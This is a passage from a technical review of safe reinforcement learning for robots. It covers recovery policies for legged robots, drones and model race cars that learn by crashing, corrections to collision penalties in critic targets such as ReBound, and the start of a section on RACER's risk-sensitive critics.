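None of the four papers reports how long its maps, models and controllers took to build. The Twizy's safety driver worked for at most 37 minutes, and writing and testing a fallback controller for a single car could easily take longer. Building one makes more sense when a laboratory trains many policies on the same car and track, as Hildisch and colleagues did.

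## Walking robots caught by a recovery policy

Unlike a braking car, a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may topple, so its fallback has to keep moving the legs until the robot stands steadily again. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with a recovery policy that takes over when the robot is close to falling and returns control when the learning policy can safely continue.

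### When the recovery policy takes over

Yang and colleagues define a "safety trigger set", which contains the states in which the robot is close to falling but the recovery policy can still save it. Their simulated robot, a 24 kg Unitree Laikago, enters the set if any of these conditions holds:

- Its body is lower than 0.40 m or higher than 0.55 m.
- It leans more than 0.26 rad (15 degrees) in any direction.
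- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It rolls sideways faster than 0.5 rad/s.

The limits on speed matter because a robot that is level but rolling quickly may soon be unable to recover. The robot counts as fallen when its body height drops below 0.10 m, which leaves the recovery policy some margin to act. The team derived the initial limits from a theory of how far a pushed robot must reach with its feet to regain its balance, then adjusted them on the real robot while it ran a random policy.

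### When the learner gets control back

The simplest rule would return control as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set. But the learner might drive the robot straight back in, and the two policies would then keep alternating, which disrupts practice. The team therefore added a forecast. It uses a simplified model that treats the robot as a single body pushed by its feet, so that the next state s′ depends linearly on the current state s and the action a:

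s′ = As + Ba

The computer applies this formula w times with the learner's actions, to predict what would happen if the learner took over now. The full rule at each step is:

1. If the robot is in the trigger set, the recovery policy acts.
2. If the recovery policy acted at the previous step and the forecast enters the trigger set within w steps, the recovery policy continues.
3. Otherwise the learner acts.

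The forecast usually covered ten steps of 0.016 seconds, or 0.16 seconds in all. Suppose the robot leans 12 degrees and is still rolling outwards at 0.4 rad/s. It is within every limit, but in 0.16 seconds it will lean nearly 4 degrees further and pass the 15-degree limit, so the recovery policy keeps control.

The table shows the effect of the forecast in simulation, when the robot learned to walk with its feet close together. Recovery RL is an earlier method that switches according to a learned prediction of failure.

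| Method | Falls in training | Uses of recovery | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 551 | 106,000 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s forecast | 335 | 116,000 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 s forecast | 204 | 194,000 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 486,000 | 894 |

Doubling the forecast to 0.32 seconds prevented many more falls and reduced the reward only slightly. Tightening the trigger set by halving the permitted sideways and rolling speeds was a much worse tradeoff, since falls dropped only from 335 to 275 while the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677. The paper also proves a bound on how much an inaccurate model can harm task performance, but not on the number of falls.

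### Four tasks in simulation and three on a real robot

The learner did not command the motors directly. It chose settings such as the stepping frequency and the sideways position of the feet, and a model predictive controller turned them into motor torques. The team set four tasks:

- *Efficient gait* rewards walking with less energy.
- *Catwalk* rewards placing the left and right feet close together.
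- *Two-leg balance* rewards standing on one front foot and the opposite rear foot.
- *Pacing* rewards matching a target speed while the legs on each side move together.

In simulation, the method had 48.6 per cent fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with. The robot still fell in 2.46 per cent of training runs on the catwalk, 7.19 per cent in two-leg balance and 9.50 per cent in pacing. Yang and colleagues say the robot fell in pacing because the recovery policy used a different gait, and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

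The real robot was a 12.7 kg Unitree A1, which trained on every task except pacing:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first, then falling | Feet 40.9% closer together than normal |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps on two legs, compared with two before |

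These times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. They cover data collection but not battery changes or automatic repositioning.

This is good evidence that a recovery policy can protect a real walking robot, but not that the forecast can, because the team switched the forecast off on the real robot. It needed too much computation for the hardware, so they had each recovery last one second instead. In simulation, the recovery policy was a neural network trained to stand still under random pushes. On the real robot, the team replaced it with a model predictive controller tuned in simulation, which worked better there, possibly because it had fewer adjustable parameters and so a smaller sim-to-real gap.

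The absence of falls in the first two tasks is encouraging, but 74 minutes is too short to rule out a true rate of about one fall every 25 minutes at the 95 per cent confidence level. The comparison with other methods on hardware is also limited, because most of them could not complete the ten runs needed for a single update without falling. Recovery RL avoided falls in its first catwalk runs, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6 per cent of the steps, which left the learner little practice.

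### Why recovery can bias learning

Many robot learners use a policy-gradient method, which makes the actions in a successful run more probable. After a run with return R, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives the recorded action, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Averaged over many runs, the formula points towards a higher return if the learner chose all the actions, but it can point the wrong way if a recovery policy chose some of them.

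Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) correct this in *SafeExplorer* by leaving out the recovery policy's steps:

R × Σ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The mask mₜ is 1 if the learner acted at step t and 0 if the recovery policy did. The return R still includes all rewards received during and after the recovery. The correction works because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the learner's actions, the recovery policy's actions and the robot's movements in response. Changing the learner's parameters changes only the learner's action probabilities, so only those probabilities contribute to the gradient. The proof assumes that the recovery policy stays fixed during training and that the robot's state alone determines when that policy acts.

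An invented example with at most two steps shows the error. A robot can either step or crouch, and the learner crouches with the same probability p, currently 0.5, in every situation.

- If the learner crouches, the run ends with a return of 1.
- If the learner steps, the robot tips. The recovery policy then makes it crouch, and the run ends with a return of 2.

The average return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p, so the true gradient is −1 and the learner should crouch less. The gradient of log π is 1/p = 2 for a crouch and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for a step.

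| Run | Probability | Return | Standard sum | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner crouches | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Learner steps, recovery policy crouches | 0.5 | 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Average of return × sum | | | +1 | −1 |

The standard update credits the learner with the recovery policy's crouch, so the robot crouches more even though stepping earns twice as much reward.

Yang and colleagues instead stored the action that the learner had proposed, not the one the recovery policy carried out, and subtracted 1 from the reward at each time step of recovery. This relabelling adds no bias in the example, although Daneshmand and colleagues consider it another source of bias. The learner's ignored proposal at the second time step is equally likely to be a crouch or a step, so its contributions of 2 and −2 to the gradient cancel on average. If we ignore the penalty, the average gradient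 is still −1, though individual estimates are noisier.

Importance sampling is the usual way to correct for data collected by another policy. It weights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the recovery policy's. It fails when the recovery policy always gives the same action in the same state, as many hand-designed controllers do, because such a policy has no probability density to divide by.

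### How SafeExplorer learns from a rescue

Masking removes the error but also discards any information the learner could have gained from the recovery steps. SafeExplorer, which builds on the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, gets some of this information back in two ways.

The critic can work out the value of a rescue from how long it took. If a rescue lasts k steps and succeeds, the value at its start is

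γᵏ × (value of the state in which the learner regains control)

With γ at 0.99, a five-step rescue keeps 95 per cent of the later value, while a 159-step rescue keeps only 20 per cent. This discounting favours policies that avoid situations needing long rescues. The formula is exact only if both the robot and the recovery policy behave without random variation.

The learner also imitates the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful rescues, to avoid copying actions that preceded a fall. The region in which the learner may act starts small and widens during training, so the learner depends less on recovery as it improves.

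All of SafeExplorer's results come from simulation. The simulated robots were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane; Ant, a four-legged body that moves in three dimensions; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives average falls over ten training runs. The last two columns give the ratio of ordinary PPO's falls to SafeExplorer's, first excluding and then including falls from training the recovery policy.

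| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction without those falls | Reduction with those falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots, but correcting the gradient does not by itself explain the improvement. Compared with the biased update, masking alone increased falls from 165 to 306 on HalfCheetah and from about 4,500 to 50,000 on Ant, and reduced them only on the Go1, from 2,844 to 972. Evidently, an unbiased update can be worse than a biased one if it has too little data to learn from. On Ant, whose recovery policy often failed, imitating successful rescues made the largest difference.

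The Go1 also trained for far longer than Yang and colleagues' robot did on hardware. Its 16 million steps represent about 44 hours of robot time, during which it fell roughly once every three minutes. The two studies count falls differently. Daneshmand and colleagues count a fall as soon as the Go1's body drops below 0.22 m, a height at which Yang's A1 would not yet have triggered its recovery policy.

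The simulated comparison also included a version of Yang's method, with which the Go1 fell 5,410 times. This version lacked the forecast and used Daneshmand's trigger and recovery policy, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

### A weak recovery policy can be worse than none

A further simulated test used Walker2D, a two-legged walker that falls quickly and often. Before training, Daneshmand and colleagues measured the quality of three recovery policies. They let an unassisted walker stumble, saved 200 states from which it would almost certainly fall within 15 to 20 steps, and started each recovery policy from those states. The share of stumbles from which a policy returned the walker to safety is its catch rate. They then trained a walker with each of the three, and one without any:

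| Catch rate of the recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls to about a quarter of the number in training without protection, but it also reduced the reward by 25 per cent. The two weaker policies roughly tripled the number of falls, and the walker learned almost nothing with either.

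A recovery policy that rescues 72 per cent of hopeless stumbles can still increase falls. This one probably did so because it also took over in many situations that were not hopeless. In this test, it took over when the walker had gone at most a quarter of the way from its normal posture to a fall. The learner might have survived many of these small wobbles on its own, but each takeover carried a risk of falling under the recovery policy. The interruptions also left the learner with less practice.

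The competence threshold for this walker is a catch rate between 72 and 97 per cent, and nobody has measured it for other robots. Ant's recovery policy helped even though it completed only 70 to 91 per cent of its rescues, but those rescues include easy wobbles, so the percentages are not comparable with the catch rates. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training the walker. The reward a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict how well it protected the walker.

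Even a good recovery policy needs a trigger that starts it in time. An earlier trigger combined height in metres and tilt in radians into a single distance from normal standing. A walker could collapse straight downwards without that distance reaching the limit, so the recovery policy never started. With this trigger, the 97 per cent policy prevented only about 7 to 13 per cent of the falls. The improved trigger divided height and tilt by the amounts that would count as a fall, so both collapsing and tipping over reached the limit.

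### A teacher that protects and instructs

SafeExplorer's learner imitates successful rescues in addition to its main training. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) makes learning from rescues central. Its learner, called the student, shares control with a teacher, a controller derived from the robot's physics. The teacher handles only safety, while the student must also perform the task well.

The designers first set safety limits for quantities such as the robot's tilt. They then multiply every limit by a number η between 0 and 1 to obtain a smaller region in which the student may act. If the safety limit for tilt were 0.5 rad and η were 0.6, the teacher would take over at 0.3 rad. The gap between the two limits allows for delays in the sensors, the computer and the motors. Mao and colleagues call the teacher safe if it meets three conditions during every takeover:

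- The robot stays within the safety limits throughout.
- Every command is one that the designers permit.
- The robot is back in the student's region by the end.

The computer stores the teacher's and student's actions in separate replay buffers, and the student learns from both. The student uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the value of an action whichever policy chose it, so mixing the policies does not cause the bias that SafeExplorer corrects. As with the cars trained behind a safety filter, though, the data do not show what would have happened after a dangerous action if the teacher had not taken over.

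Near-falls are rare, so a random sample of experience would contain few of them. Mao and colleagues therefore draw more examples from the teacher's buffer when the robot is closer to danger. They summarise the robot's state in a number V, which is 0 at the target state and below 1 throughout an oval region inside the safety limits. In the simplest version, a batch of L examples includes L × V from the teacher, rounded up and capped at L. In a batch of five, the student gets one teacher example when V is 0.1 and four when V is 0.7.

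Mao and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart-pole (a cart that balances a hinged pole), and concluded that it is effective. The method's safety still depends on the teacher meeting its three conditions on the actual robot, including on ground that the designers did not foresee. Mao and colleagues themselves criticise earlier systems for assuming that a controller built from a physics model stays safe when the model no longer fits.

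### Has the engineer already solved the task?

Anyone who can build a good recovery policy may already have solved much of the task, and Yang's experiments partly support this objection. A model predictive controller moved the A1's legs throughout, so the robot could trot before the learner had any experience, and training then adjusted how it walked. But the learner did add something, because the recovery controller could not have walked with 34 per cent less energy or placed the feet 40.9 per cent closer together.

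The objection is stronger when the task itself is balancing. After 28 minutes of two-leg balancing, the recovery controller was still acting in two-thirds of the steps, even though the team had already trained the policy in simulation. Walker2D is a clearer case, because protection prevented falls but produced a policy that walked poorly by itself. When the best recovery policy was switched off after training, the walker's reward fell from 636 to 260, whereas a walker trained without protection earned 861.

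In Ant, by contrast, the policy trained with recovery did well without it. It earned a reward of 3,124 with recovery switched off, compared with 299 for ordinary PPO, even though the recovery policy had learned only to stay upright and often failed at that. The Go1 was an intermediate case, losing about 11 per cent of its reward when recovery was switched off.

In all three of SafeExplorer's main tests, building the recovery policy took 38 to 63 per cent as many simulated steps as the main training. On Ant, it also caused about 20 times as many falls as the protected training that followed. These falls matter less if they happen in simulation, and a laboratory can reuse the policy. If 40 training runs share one recovery policy, the overall reduction in falls rises from 2.0-fold to 29-fold on Ant and from 2.8-fold to 18-fold on the Go1.

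If a simulator is good enough to train the recovery policy, engineers could also train the walking policy there. Learning on hardware with a recovery policy makes sense only if the recovery policy transfers from simulation to the real robot better than the task policy would. Yang's catwalk and efficient gait are promising examples because a controller tuned in simulation protected a walking policy that learned from scratch on the robot. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a task in which the robot spends most of its time close to falling.

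## Small cars and drones that are allowed to crash

Safety drivers, fallback controllers and recovery policies are all meant to act before a failure. But if a crash breaks nothing and the robot can start again within seconds, preventing crashes may take more effort than recovering from them. A robot that is allowed to crash doesn't need a map of the track edge, a model of its tyres or a person watching it. It also learns which states are dangerous by entering them, which a safety filter would prevent.

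### A drone that crashed on purpose

Human pilots don't fly into obstacles they can avoid, so recordings of good flying contain few examples of what to avoid. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) collected these examples by fitting a cheap hobby drone with a protective hull and deliberately crashing it 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. This took about 40 hours of flying, or one collision every 12 to 13 seconds.

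The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered an impact. It then used its camera images to return to the starting point and chose another direction. It repeated this until it had a crash it could not recover from by itself. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so the team considered the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible, though they don't report how many hulls they used.

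The learning was supervised and used no reward or critic. The computer labelled images from the start of each flight as safe for flying straight ahead and images from just before the impact as unsafe, and a neural network learned to tell them apart. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part, the right part and the whole of its camera image. If the way ahead looked unsafe, it turned towards the safer side.

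At six test sites, two of which had appeared in training, the drone that had learned from crashes flew two to nine times as far before a collision as one steered by a controller that estimated distances from the camera image. In a narrow hallway, with and without chairs, it also flew further than human pilots who saw only the drone's camera image. In a corridor with a glass door, it flew only a third as far as the pilots did.

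### How a model car practises alone

In FastRLAP, Stachowicz and colleagues let a tenth-scale race car crash while it learned to drive by RL. A person first drives the car slowly round the course once, which takes 17 to 70 seconds indoors. The program takes a few checkpoints from this lap, three or four on each indoor course. Some are 40 metres apart and out of sight of each other, so the car has to find its own route between them. Half of every training batch also comes from this lap, so the critic can learn from a complete lap before the policy can drive one.

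Practice then runs as follows:

1. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a steering angle and a speed. It uses the last three camera images, the car's motion, and the direction and distance to the next checkpoint.
2. When the car reaches a checkpoint, the program selects the next one.
3. If the car's sideways acceleration exceeds a threshold, the program records a collision. If the car has moved less than half a metre in three seconds, the program treats it as stuck.
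4. A scripted recovery policy picks a random steering angle, reverses a short distance and hands control back.

The car needs the script because its policy cannot drive it backward. The lowest speed the policy can choose is 0.5 m/s, so if the car hits a wall, it will keep pushing until the script takes over.

With a as the sideways acceleration in m/s², the reward at each step is

r = speed towards the next checkpoint − 10 (if stuck) − 0.2 × |a| (if in collision)

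An impact that jolts the car sideways at 30 m/s² brings a penalty of 6, which equals the reward from two steps of driving at 3 m/s. If the car is then stuck for three seconds, it loses much more, because it misses 30 steps of driving that would have earned a reward of 90 at the same speed.

The program doesn't slow the car down in unfamiliar places. The main limit on how hard the car can crash is its speed cap, which is 3.5 m/s indoors and higher outdoors.

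### Lap times and collisions

Of the three indoor courses, Indoor-A was a 70-metre loop through a carpeted building with glass walls, Indoor-B was a 120-metre loop on slippery tiles, and Indoor-C was a short course with two hairpin bends. The expert in the table is a person who drove the car by remote control while watching it from outside.

| Course | Demonstration lap | Learner's best lap | Median of learner's last five laps | Expert's lap | Collisions in training |
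|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor-A | 54 s | 32.7 s | 39.0 s | 25 s | 82 |
| Indoor-B | 70 s | 44.2 s | 65.7 s | 43 s | 135 |
| Indoor-C | 17 s | 10.9 s | 11.7 s | 7 s | 126 |
| Outdoor-D | 43 s | 17.1 s | 22.7 s | 18 s | no total given |
| Outdoor-E | 160 s | 62.1 s | 94.0 s | 40 s | no total given |

Stachowicz and colleagues claim lap times within 5 per cent of the expert's. The best laps on Indoor-B and Outdoor-D were that close, but the best lap was 31 per cent slower than the expert's on Indoor-A and more than 50 per cent slower on Indoor-C and Outdoor-E. The best lap on Indoor-B was also unusually fast, since the median of the last five laps there was 53 per cent slower than the expert's and only 6 per cent faster than the slow demonstration.

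The expert had a better view than the car. On Indoor-C, the team also timed a person who drove using only the view from the car. That driver's best lap took 11.1 seconds, slightly slower than the learner's, and a typical lap included two collisions. After less than an hour of practice, the car did about as well as a person with the same information.

Crashing did not always teach the car to stop crashing:

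| Course | Laps | Collisions per lap, all training | Collisions per lap, last five laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor-A | 33 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Indoor-B | 18 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Indoor-C | 46 | 2.7 | 0 |

The car finished with five clean laps only on Indoor-C. On Indoor-B, one of the two courses where it nearly matched the expert, it still hit something about four times a lap. This is partly because a glancing collision reduces the reward only slightly if the car keeps most of its speed.

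Pretraining and a demonstration lap prevented many of the car's collisions. The network that processes the camera images had already trained on recordings of a different, slower robot driving outdoors. Without this pretraining, the car had 9.7 collisions per lap on Indoor-C instead of 2.7. Without the demonstration lap, it had 22.9 per lap and completed only nine laps. A team that accepts crashes can therefore still reduce them with little effort, in this case by using existing recordings and less than a minute of human driving.

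### What automatic recovery contributes

The team tested automatic resets on a simulated dirt track. The robot completed its first lap in 173 seconds with the scripted recovery. Without it, the robot kept getting stuck and took 405 seconds.

The robot continued to do worse without the script after the first lap. Its best lap took 21.7 seconds without the script and 18.0 seconds with it. Over the whole run, it collided 156 times without the script and 48 times with it, possibly because a stuck robot hits the same obstacle repeatedly. The paper lists only one run of each version, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

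The simulated robot's policy could also reverse and turn on the spot, so it had a chance of learning to free itself. The real car's policy could do neither, so without the script a person would probably have had to free the car after many collisions, and the system would have lost its main advantage over a safety driver.

### The hidden collision penalty

A robot that is allowed to crash must still learn how bad a crash is. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) argue in *ReBound* that the usual method greatly overestimates a crash's severity when the robot can recover and drive on.

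The usual method treats a collision as the end of the task, so the critic's target leaves out all later reward. This makes sense if the episode ends there, but not if the car reverses away from the wall and soon earns reward again.

Suppose that the car crashes after n steps, that recovery takes another m steps without reward, and that the value of driving on from there is V. Let E be the discounted reward up to and including the crash, with any crash penalty in the reward function already subtracted. The car's actual return is

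G = E + γⁿ⁺ᵐV

The usual target trains the critic to predict a return of only E, leaving out the term γⁿ⁺ᵐV. Honda and colleagues call this missing term the hidden collision penalty. It acts as an extra penalty for crashing that is not in the reward function. The penalty grows as the crash gets closer, as the car gets better at driving (which raises V) and as recovery gets faster. Improving the recovery controller therefore makes the usual target less accurate.

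To find out what a crash should cost, compare it with an imaginary crash from which the car recovers instantly. The return would then be E + γⁿV. Relative to that,

loss under the usual target = γⁿV

actual loss from the delay = γⁿV − γⁿ⁺ᵐV = γⁿ(1 − γᵐ)V

As an example, take a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 20 steps ahead and a post-recovery value of 1. The usual target loses 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, however long the recovery takes. The actual loss depends on the recovery time:

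| Recovery time | Loss under the usual target | Actual loss from the delay | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 38 steps | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 10 steps | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

With a 10-step recovery, the usual target makes the crash look about ten times as bad as it is. Recoveries in Honda's simulations took 38 steps on average and could not take only 10, because the recovery controller keeps control until the car has gone 30 steps without a collision.

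The hidden penalty for a reset is sometimes useful. The Twizy's reward included no explicit penalty for leaving the lane, so counting the driving after each reset would have removed most of the training signal for staying in it.

### How ReBound corrects the price

ReBound treats the action that caused the crash and the whole recovery as a single long step. Its basic target is

target = r + γᴸ Q(s″, π(s″))

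where s″ is the situation in which the policy regains control. L is the number of steps until then, which is 1 during ordinary driving and 1 + m after a crash. The critic thus learns that a crash delays future reward without destroying it. The reward function still contains an explicit penalty, proportional to the car's speed just before impact.

An earlier method also counts the reward after recovery, but it discounts the recovery as though it took one step, ignoring how long it actually takes. Honda and colleagues say that the critic then overestimates the value of crashing and that learning becomes unstable.

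ReBound's task also never ends. When the discount factor is close to 1, rewards from the distant future make every estimate large, which hides the small differences between actions. The algorithm therefore subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at each step. It subtracts correspondingly more after a long step, so all the values shift equally and the ranking of actions stays the same.

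### How the price changes the driving

An invented example shows why a race car needs the right price. Suppose a slow line round the track earns 1 per step and never leads to a crash. A faster line earns 1.2 per step but has a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash at each step, or one crash per 200 steps on average. The discount factor is 0.99, and there is no explicit penalty. The critic would value the two lines as follows:

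| Way of counting a crash | Slow line | Fast line | Preferred line |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the task | 100 | 80 | Slow |
| Delay of 38 steps | 100 | 104 | Fast |
| Delay of 60 steps | 100 | 98 | Slow |

When recovery takes 38 steps, the fast line has the better average reward. The car earns 240 in 200 steps, then nothing for 38, for an average of slightly more than 1 per step. The usual target would still make the car choose the slow line. If recovery takes 60 steps, the average falls to 0.92, and the slow line is better.

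Honda's car makes 20 decisions a second, so in this example a car on the fast line would crash about every ten seconds. ReBound correctly accounts for the time lost to crashes but doesn't otherwise discourage them, so designers who want fewer crashes must add an explicit penalty.

Honda and colleagues checked the theory on recorded simulated driving. Far from a collision, the return was about 26. Just before impact, it fell almost to zero if the collision ended the task, but by only about a third if driving continued. The usual critic could not reproduce the steep drop accurately, even though it was trained to predict that return. The smaller drop was easier to learn, so ReBound's critic was more accurate near the walls, where good estimates matter most for a fast car.

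They then changed the recovery time in the recordings and trained new critics. The share of post-recovery value that ReBound's critic retained fell from 80 to 31 per cent as the recovery time rose from 30 to 640 steps. The usual critic's share hardly changed, as the formula predicts.

### ReBound on a real car

For the hardware test, Honda and colleagues used a tenth-scale car on an indoor loop about 13 metres long and 2 metres wide. Flexible ducting formed the walls, so the car could hit them but not leave the track. The policy steered using lidar, motion and wheel-speed readings and needed no map. After each collision, a conventional controller planned a way out using a simple model of the car that is reasonably accurate at low speed, where the tyres hardly slip.

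The team trained one policy with ReBound and one with the usual target. They compared both with the conventional controller driving by itself, from ten starting positions:

| Driver | Average speed when driving on after collisions | Average speed when the run ended at the first collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.40 m/s | 1.56 m/s |
| Policy trained with the usual target | 1.36 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
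| Policy trained with ReBound | 2.00 m/s | 2.01 m/s |

Honda and colleagues describe the real car's collisions but do not count them. The policy trained with the usual target was still colliding and recovering late in training. The conventional controller also collided often, because its model ignores tyre slip. ReBound's policy improved markedly after about 600 episodes and drove continuous laps in the second half of training. Although ReBound lowers the learner's estimate of the harm from a crash, its policy seems to have crashed least.

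The evidence for this is thin, because each method had only one training run on the real track. ReBound's return also varied widely with the starting position, averaging 68 with a standard deviation of 56. After further training on a second, wider course, its policy averaged 20.5 metres per episode, compared with 5.6 for the conventional controller. The standard deviation was again about as large as the average.

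ReBound's benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. The real car used an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. When Honda and colleagues added ReBound to SAC, which does no such planning, the return rose on two simulated courses but fell from 257 to 187 on a third. They leave the reason for the drop to future work.

### When every collision counts as a failure

Some robots must avoid all collisions once they are in use. A delivery robot that bumps into a chair has failed even if it drives on two seconds later. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore let a robot continue after a collision during training, but still treat the collision as the end of the episode when computing the critic's target.

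Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal through a room full of obstacles. Normally the simulator moves the robot to a new starting position after each collision, but they gave it a collision budget, K, and reset it only after K collisions. With a budget of two, the robot gets a second try at the obstacle it has just hit. The critic is still trained as if each collision ends all reward. The algorithm also discards the first collision-free step after a collision, so that the critic isn't trained to treat driving on from a crash as part of the task.

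With a budget of two, the average success rate over ten training runs rose from 93 to 96 per cent in the training environment and from 74 to 80 per cent in an unfamiliar one. The robot also needed at least 36.7 per cent fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50, 70 and 80 per cent.

Larger budgets helped less, and with a budget of 50 the robot did worse than with immediate resets throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle fills the replay buffer with nearly identical collisions. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding a collision if the robot's heading had hardly changed since the previous step. At a budget of 50 and a threshold of 3 degrees, this removed 94 per cent of the recorded collisions. Their robot had no recovery controller, so the result is not evidence against systems that reverse away from each obstacle. It does show that a robot learns little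 from an extra crash unless that crash differs from earlier ones.

Honda and colleagues object that without resets to a new position, this approach amounts to the usual target, including its hidden penalty. That is true, but Wang and colleagues intend the penalty. The two groups want different things from the finished robot. A race car that loses two seconds in a crash can still set a good average speed, so ReBound's crash penalty suits its task. A robot that must never touch anything should learn to treat a collision as a total loss.

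Even so, the usual target may not be best for training a robot to avoid collisions. In the real-car tests that stopped at the first collision, ReBound's policy earned an average return of 73, and the policy trained with the usual target earned 2. If a milder collision penalty makes the critic more accurate near walls, it may also make the robot better at avoiding them, but one training run on one track is too little evidence to tell. Wang and colleagues tested their finished policies on real robots but did all the training in simulation, so they have not shown how many collisions a real robot would have while training with their method.

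### What must not break

Honda and colleagues state that ReBound's recovery controller can be relied on only if collisions damage neither the track nor the vehicle. FastRLAP depends on much the same condition, since a car with a bent axle can't reverse after a collision and continue. Gandhi and colleagues relaxed this condition slightly by using parts that were cheap to replace.

The condition has to hold for a whole series of crashes. If each crash had a 1 per cent chance of breaking something, a car that crashed 135 times would have only a 26 per cent chance of finishing undamaged. Stachowicz and colleagues count collisions but not repairs, so their results don't show how often crashes damaged the car. Soft walls, a protective hull and a speed cap lower the chance of damage per crash, which probably matters more than a small reduction in the number of crashes.

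ReBound's formula also covers cases where the condition fails. If a broken part takes ten minutes to replace, a car that makes 20 decisions a second loses 12,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value after the repair is then close to zero, and ReBound's target is practically the same as the usual one. Treating a crash as the end of the task is therefore a good approximation when the crash ends the day's practice. Honda and colleagues leave such failures to future work.

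Harm to other people is harder to include, because the formula measures only the robot's own lost time. If a car knocks someone over and drives on two seconds later, ReBound penalizes it for the two seconds and for its speed at impact. The experiments avoided this problem mainly by using light, slow vehicles, which crash with a small fraction of the energy of even a slow full-sized car. Stachowicz and colleagues acknowledge that FastRLAP has no explicit safety mechanism and that a larger vehicle, which could seriously damage itself, would probably need one.

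Even a small car may benefit from crashing less. Stachowicz and Levine compared a more cautious learner with the type used in FastRLAP. The cautious car had two failures instead of four and reached a higher final speed, 3.32 m/s instead of 2.92 m/s.

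## A small off-road car trained to crash less often

The more cautious learner in that comparison had neither a safety driver nor a fallback controller with a guarantee. Stachowicz and Levine call it RACER, short for Risk-sensitive Actor Critic with Epistemic Robustness. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data can reduce it, unlike "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as a loose stone deflecting a wheel. They argue that epistemic uncertainty causes most of the catastrophic failures during training, because the robot has not yet learned which actions are dangerous. RACER therefore avoids actions whose results it cannot predict well until its predictions improve.

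The car was a tenth-scale model, based on the F1Tenth design, that drove outdoors on uneven ground. It had no camera or lidar. The policy received the car's speed, its motion-sensor readings and the directions to the next two checkpoints, calculated from GPS. As in FastRLAP, the car earned reward for speed towards the next checkpoint.

### Predicting a range of returns

An ordinary critic outputs only the average return, which a rare rollover hardly changes. RACER's critic outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns. Training updates this distribution much as it would update a single estimate. Suppose the possible returns are 0, 10, 20 and so on, the car has just earned a reward of 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the critic gives some probability to a return of 20 from the next situation, that probability moves to 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. Because 21 is not one of the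 possible returns, nine-tenths of the probability goes to 20 and one-tenth to 30.

The policy then maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst share of cases:

CVaR = average of Z over the worst (1 − α) of outcomes

Here Z is the uncertain return. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 0.9 gives the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. The table shows the effect on an action that returns 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

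| Chance of failure | Ordinary average | Worst tenth (α = 0.9) | Worst hundredth (α = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 0 |
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A 5 per cent chance of failure lowers the ordinary average by 5 points and the worst-tenth average by 50. But above a 10 per cent chance, the worst-tenth average is the same for a bad action and a worse one. This happens to the worst-hundredth average from 1 per cent upwards, which may be why extreme caution worked badly. In simulation, the car's final speed fell sharply once α reached 0.95.

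RACER also simplifies the mathematics by ignoring past reward and applying CVaR only to the return expected from the current situation onwards. A policy that maximised the worst-tenth return of a whole run would have to take past reward into account, because the best level of risk depends on how well the car has done so far.

### How disagreement between critics produces caution

A single critic can give confident but wrong estimates for situations it wasn't trained on, so RACER trains several critics independently. Their estimates tend to differ where they have little data, as do the predictions of SOOPER's models of the car.

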